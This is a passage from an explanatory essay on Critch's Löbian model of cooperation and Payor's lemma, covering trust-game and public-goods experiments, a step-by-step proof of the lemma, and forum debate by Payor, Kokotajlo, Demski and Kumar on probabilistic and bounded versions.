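| Kind | £0, £0 | 38% | 40% | 0.49 |
| Needy | −£1.50, £0 | 32% | 52% | 0.70 |

In the kind and needy versions, trustees who felt trusted were much more likely to be trustworthy. Feeling trusted made no difference in the gratuitous version, where trustees gained from being trusted only if they violated the trust. On average, trusters' expectations of trustworthiness were about right in two versions but far too pessimistic in the needy one. In that version, a strong tendency to live up to trust did not make people confident that others would.

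The correlation between guesses and choices could also arise because trustees who already mean to keep faith assume that everyone expects this of people. Bacharach and colleagues argue that such projection would produce the same relationship in all three versions, but they found three different ones. They also reject the explanation that a social norm drives both the guess and the choice, because it would not explain why the two rise together within a single version.

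Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues (2007) were not convinced and ran a more direct test in *Testing Guilt Aversion*. They showed each player the partner's actual guess, without having told the partner that they would pass it on. In one of their three experiments, a student in Bergen could send 50 Norwegian kroner to another, who received 250 and decided how much to give back. If people live up to expectations, those who saw a high guess should have returned more. The correlation was 0.085 across 88 pairs. In the other two experiments it was −0.075 across 84 pairs and −0.071 across 44. None of these correlations differs significantly from zero, and Ellingsen and colleagues suggest that the false consensus effect may account for the earlier findings.

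This is the better test of cause and effect, and it counts against a large general effect of being trusted, though samples of this size could miss a modest one. An average near zero could also hide opposite reactions. Bacharach and colleagues had suggested that a trustee with little sympathy for the truster might feel taken for granted if the truster showed high confidence. Low expectations may also reduce trustworthiness even if high ones barely raise it. Reuben, Sapienza and Zingales (2009), in *Is Mistrust Self-Fulfilling?*, found that people behaved in an untrustworthy way when they saw that little was expected of them.

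Critch's example depends more on what a person expects *from* the others. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, measured how people respond to such expectations. They put 44 students in Zurich into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens to keep or contribute. Each contributed token paid 0.4 tokens to every member, so the contributor lost 0.6 and the group received 1.6 in total. Each student filled in a table stating how much they would give for every possible average contribution by the other three, and in each group one member's table determined that member's real contribution. The students played the game only once, so nobody could gain by building a reputation.

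Half of the students were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the others gave more. About 30% gave nothing whatever the others did. Another 14% roughly matched the others up to half of the tokens, then gave less as the others gave more. Critch's assumption that people cooperate when they expect others to therefore fits many people, but a group needs it to hold for all or most of its members. If half of all people are conditional cooperators, a random group of four has a one in sixteen chance of consisting entirely of them. Critch has friends and family in mind, though, and they are not a random group.

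Even the conditional cooperators mostly gave a little less than the others, and only 12% of the entries in their tables were above an exact match. Fischbacher and colleagues infer that contributions would spiral downward if such people played repeatedly. Cooperation between Critch and Bob spirals upward instead, because each tries to be slightly nicer than the other. *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* (2022) warns that tables of this kind may make confused people look like conditional cooperators. The Zurich students had all correctly answered ten questions about the payoffs, which should have reduced the problem.

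Other studies find the same link when people have to guess what others will do. In *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation*, people contributed between 0.63 and 1.03 units more for each extra unit they expected from others, depending on the sample. Raising the return on contributions had little effect on their expectations or contributions. *Social Value Orientation, Expectations, and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Pletzer, Balliet and colleagues, 2018) combined 33 studies with 4,793 participants. People who cared about others' outcomes expected more cooperation, which partly explained why they cooperated more. Even people who mainly cared about their own outcomes were more likely to cooperate when they expected their partner to, although they would have earned more in these games by defecting.

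Pletzer and colleagues think people form an expectation about whether others will cooperate before deciding whether to cooperate themselves. If people instead cooperated first and then justified it by telling themselves that others would too, the link between expectation and cooperation should be stronger in studies that ask about expectations after the decision. An earlier meta-analysis of 104 studies found no such difference. This makes self-justification less likely, but a person's cooperative character might still lead them both to cooperate and to expect cooperation, with neither causing the other.

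To rule that out, experimenters have to change people's expectations. *Assessing the effects of pandemic risk on cooperation and social norms* reports an experiment that did so by giving people information about their group. Average contributions were 31 points when people had reason to think that most others neither gave much nor believed one should. They rose to 42 when people learned that most others gave at least 50 points. So expecting cooperation causes some cooperation, as the functional claim requires. But contributions reached 49 when people learned that most others believed one *should* give at least 50, and whether the others were actually giving then made no difference. That looks more like acting from obligation, as when Alice picks up Bob because it is her job.

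## How did readers respond, and what did Payor's lemma change?

The post about feelings drew almost no response. Critch's profile on LessWrong lists it with 23 points and no comments, while the two posts that led up to it have 17 and 8 comments. The people who later developed the mathematics wrote mostly about programs and did not return to his sequence of feelings.

Writers elsewhere on the forum disagree about whether people cooperate this way. One finds it plausible that much real-world cooperation is approximately Löbian, though people only loosely resemble each other in the way the theory requires. Another doubts that people compute anything Löbian, and thinks they take a leap of faith at some point and act as though everyone knew that everyone would cooperate.

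On February 5, 2023, less than three weeks after the post about feelings, Critch published a simpler argument in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, which replaces Löb's theorem with a lemma by James Payor. The new post has 34 comments and 136 points.

### A proof without Ψ

Payor's lemma is:

If ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then ⊢ x.

Let x be "everyone in the group cooperates". In a plain-language version from March 2023, Critch calls a group trustworthy if □x → x holds for it, meaning that if the group verifies that it will cooperate, it does. A group can fail to be trustworthy because a formal verifier may have bugs or people may misunderstand the group they belong to. The lemma assumes that the group will cooperate if it verifies that it is trustworthy.

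| Line | In symbols | Why it holds | In words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x → (□x → x) | An "if … then" statement is true whenever its second part is | If the group cooperates, it is trustworthy. |
| 2 | □x → □(□x → x) | From line 1 | If the group verifiably cooperates, it is verifiably trustworthy. |
| 3 | □(□x → x) → x | Assumption | If the group verifies that it is trustworthy, it will cooperate. |
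| 4 | □x → x | From lines 2 and 3 | The group is trustworthy. |
| 5 | □(□x → x) | From line 4, which the system has now proved | The group is verifiably trustworthy. |
| 6 | x | From lines 3 and 5 | The group cooperates. |

The proof needs neither the sentence Ψ nor the rule that whatever is provable is provably provable. It therefore works even in K, the weakest of the standard modal logics, as Kumar (2023) points out in *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma*. Critch counts about 6 lines of logic, compared with about 18 for an argument that starts by proving Löb's theorem. His earlier six-line proof of that theorem was short because it assumed Löb's Lemma.

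Some self-reference remains, but it has moved from Ψ to the group's own rule for deciding whether to cooperate, which mentions the group's cooperation.

Using Payor's lemma would make the emotional example easier to believe, since few people would recognize a feeling like Ψ in themselves. With the lemma, a person only has to sense that the group would cooperate if expected to, find that this is true, and join in.

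However, the shorter proof assumes more about the group. In the January post, Critch's friends cooperate if they come to expect cooperation. Line 3 requires them to cooperate once they have verified that expecting cooperation *would* make them cooperate, even if nobody expects it yet. By Löb's theorem, the two assumptions are equivalent for programs that reason in Peano arithmetic, but people can satisfy the January assumption without satisfying line 3. For example, the two stag hunters know that they would hunt stag if they both expected to, but they may still go after hares.

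Hunters who did satisfy line 3 for the stag would hunt it. The lemma can therefore determine which of two self-fulfilling expectations comes true, but only because its assumption already favors one of them.

Critch's theorem about programs also gives each agent its own proof system. In a group of Alice, Bob and Carol, each cooperates if they find a proof of the statement "if all three of us can prove that we will all cooperate, then we will". Together, their three rules amount to line 3, with "all three can prove" in place of the box. The systems can differ, but each must include Peano arithmetic, so all three can use any proof that needs only arithmetic. People are not guaranteed to have a shared basis for reasoning like this.

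### Cooperating by choice

In the comments, Payor explained how he came up with the lemma. In his explanation, Alice works out what Bob will do, but assumes that whenever Bob checks whether she cooperates, he finds that she does. This assumption stops the regress of Alice thinking about Bob thinking about Alice. If A is "Alice cooperates" and B is "Bob cooperates", she looks for a proof of □A → B and cooperates if she finds one.

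Payor dislikes Löbian proofs as a model of cooperation. He wants agents to reason correctly about how their actions affect each other, see that mutual cooperation is possible, and then choose it, but two FairBots do none of these things.

Suppose Alice cooperates if and only if she can prove □A → B. A short proof in the same comments shows that she nevertheless behaves exactly like FairBot.

- If she cooperates, she has a proof of □A → B. Anyone can verify that her search succeeded, so her cooperation is provable, and it is also provable that it is provable. Combining this with □A → B gives a proof of B.
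- If she has a proof of B, it also gives her a proof of □A → B, so she cooperates.

Alice therefore cooperates exactly when she can prove that Bob does. Like FairBot, she is safe from exploitation if Peano arithmetic is sound. Payor's construction leads to cooperation with the same opponents as FairBot, but by different reasoning.

Payor came to doubt that he had avoided Löb's theorem. In *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* (2023), he gave five related ways for agents to cooperate, then noticed that the same method could prove Löb's theorem. He had hoped to reach cases that the theorem doesn't cover, and wrote that his ideas might still do so, but that his explanation of why no longer worked.

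Daniel Kokotajlo, known for his forecasts of AI progress, raised a different worry about *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*. An agent that proved there is no proof of cooperation would also prove "if there is a proof that we all cooperate, then we will", because the "if" part would be false. It would therefore cooperate. Kokotajlo thought this trait would be selfless and self-destructive in most situations, and asked why any agent would give it to itself.

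Payor replied that Löb's theorem rules out proving that no proof of cooperation exists. An inconsistent system proves everything, so a system that proved even one statement unprovable would also prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind can't do that. If Bob always defects, an outside observer can see that no proof of cooperation exists, but Alice can't prove this within her own system. Payor conceded that the construction may work only because two oddities cancel out. He still trusted the underlying idea of cooperating if choosing to do so leads to a good outcome, and thought it might deserve better mathematics.

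His reply relies on □ covering proofs of every length. A system can prove that a statement has no proof shorter than some limit, so a program that has to stop searching needs carefully chosen limits. Payor sketched such a program, Alice, which looks for a proof of up to i steps that Bob would cooperate if her own cooperation had a proof slightly longer than i steps. If she finds one, she can extend it by a few steps to prove that she cooperates, which justifies her assumption about herself. Payor claimed that two such programs cooperate when their limits are large enough. Critch was also working on a bounded version of the lemma but had not written out the calculations precisely.

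Payor's follow-up also considers real groups. If Alice looks for a proof that Bob cooperates whenever she does, Bob has to rule out the possibility that she cooperates for reasons he can't check. She can avoid this problem by asking instead what Bob does when her cooperation is *legible*, meaning that he can verify it. Larger groups can leave the checking to a leader or a shared process that everyone can watch. This simplifies the logic, but it makes the group easier to manipulate if the leader checks badly.

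Payor also suggests that if you mostly trust your friend Bob to check things, his opinion can inform your view of the group. This is probably closer to how people judge a group than either proof is, since few people investigate every member. It also means that one poor judge of character can mislead several people.

### Reasoners who are unsure

LessWrong's *Payor's Lemma*, a page that collects posts on the topic, gives two reasons for preferring the lemma to Löb's theorem. The lemma is simpler, and it may still work for agents that use probabilities instead of proofs. The second reason matters more for people, because they are rarely certain about each other.

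Abram Demski, who studies how agents reason about themselves, compared Payor's lemma with Löb's theorem in *Comparing Payor & Löb* (2025). He calls □x "belief" and □(□x → x) "trust", meaning the belief that one's belief in x would be accurate. Löb's theorem shows that trust implies belief. Line 2 of Payor's proof shows that belief implies trust, so the two are equivalent.

This equivalence fails for an uncertain reasoner. A weather forecaster can be confident that her forecasts of rain are accurate without expecting rain tomorrow. Likewise, someone can trust that a group would cooperate if expected to and still think cooperation unlikely, perhaps because the members have never met.

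Demski also finds Löbian cooperation fragile. One agent might reason in Peano arithmetic (PA) and another in PA+1, which adds the axiom that PA is consistent. The choice between these systems should hardly matter to someone confident that both are sound, yet it can determine whether the agents cooperate.

He had already proposed a probabilistic version of Payor's lemma in March 2023. In this version, □x means that x has a probability above some fixed threshold, such as 90%. He assumed two things:

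1. If the system proves a, then a has probability 1.
2. If the system proves a → b, then b is at least as probable as a.

With these assumptions, all six lines of the proof hold. Löb's theorem needs a stronger rule, which would let a reasoner who believes both a → b and a conclude b. With a threshold of 90%, the reasoner might give each of those statements a probability of 91%, but b could then have a probability of only 82%. Payor's proof avoids this loss because it applies the rule only to line 1, which is certain.

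Demski was not sure that his assumptions fit a sensible theory of probability. A system that can describe its own probabilities can also form sentences such as "this sentence has a probability below one half", and adding further reasonable axioms might lead to a contradiction.

Kumar tried to remove this doubt with a 2012 logic by Paul Christiano, in which a reasoner can state its own probabilities to any precision without contradiction. Kumar's proof also assumes that a statement has probability 1 exactly when it is provable. Demski objected that this is false in Christiano's logic, and gave the counterexample "this sentence has a probability below 1". If its probability were below 1, the reasoner would be certain of that, and so certain of the sentence. Its probability must therefore be 1. This makes the sentence false, so a sound system can't prove it. Kumar later called the post's framing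 "somewhat confused" but stood by some of its intuitions.

One of those intuitions is that the most cautious member determines how much evidence a group needs before it cooperates. Kumar gives each agent its own threshold for cooperating, and the group cooperates when the evidence that it will do so exceeds every member's threshold. Similarly, one visibly doubtful person can hold up the rest of a human group.

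A commenter extended the idea to agents that only probably cooperate once their threshold is met. If three agents each do so with a probability above two thirds, there is some chance, possibly a small one, that all three cooperate. Demski found it interesting that somewhat unreliable agents could still cooperate this way, but he noted that the conclusion is weaker because it concerns the probability the agents assign to cooperation. That probability predicts what they will do only if their estimates are good.

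Kokotajlo's worry also returns when probabilistic belief replaces proof. Alice can't prove that no proof of cooperation exists, but she can easily know that she considers cooperation unlikely. Suppose she is certain that Bob will defect. Then she knows she doesn't believe everyone will cooperate, so the statement "if I believe that everyone will cooperate, everyone will" counts as true because its first part is false. If she follows the group rule, she therefore cooperates with someone she is certain will defect.

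This doesn't refute the probabilistic lemma, which assumes the whole group follows the rule, but Alice has lost the protection proofs gave her. She would need to ask what *would* happen if she expected cooperation, and the "if … then" of logic doesn't express that question. Payor had called it a "poor man's counterfactual" for a similar reason.

### When the expectation is a bad one

Critch also applied Payor's lemma to moral norms. In his account, people consider the practice "obey this norm if it holds up on reflection", and if that practice holds up, they obey the norm. He thinks moral philosophers do something very roughly like this most of the time, and many ordinary human values probably came about this way. These claims, like his percentages for Löbian cooperation, are his impressions rather than findings.

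The lemma does not require x to be good. A commenter on *Comparing Payor & Löb* objected to Demski calling □x → x "reliability" and preferred "hope for x", because the formula describes a willingness to bring x about once one believes in it. If x is bad, this willingness is "harmful fatalism". For example, people who withdraw their money because they expect a bank to fail help cause that failure.

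The commenter's remedy is for agents to judge x before they act on it. A new group doesn't yet know what it wants, so its members have to ask whether they would act on a shared hope for x, and they should do so only if x is good. The comment compares this to an assurance contract, in which people pledge money to a project on the condition that enough others pledge too. Signing is easier than donating unconditionally, and the project is funded if everyone signs, but people sign only if they want the project to happen. In Critch's sequence of feelings, the sense that the group is wholesome may serve as this judgment, though no line of the proof corresponds to it.
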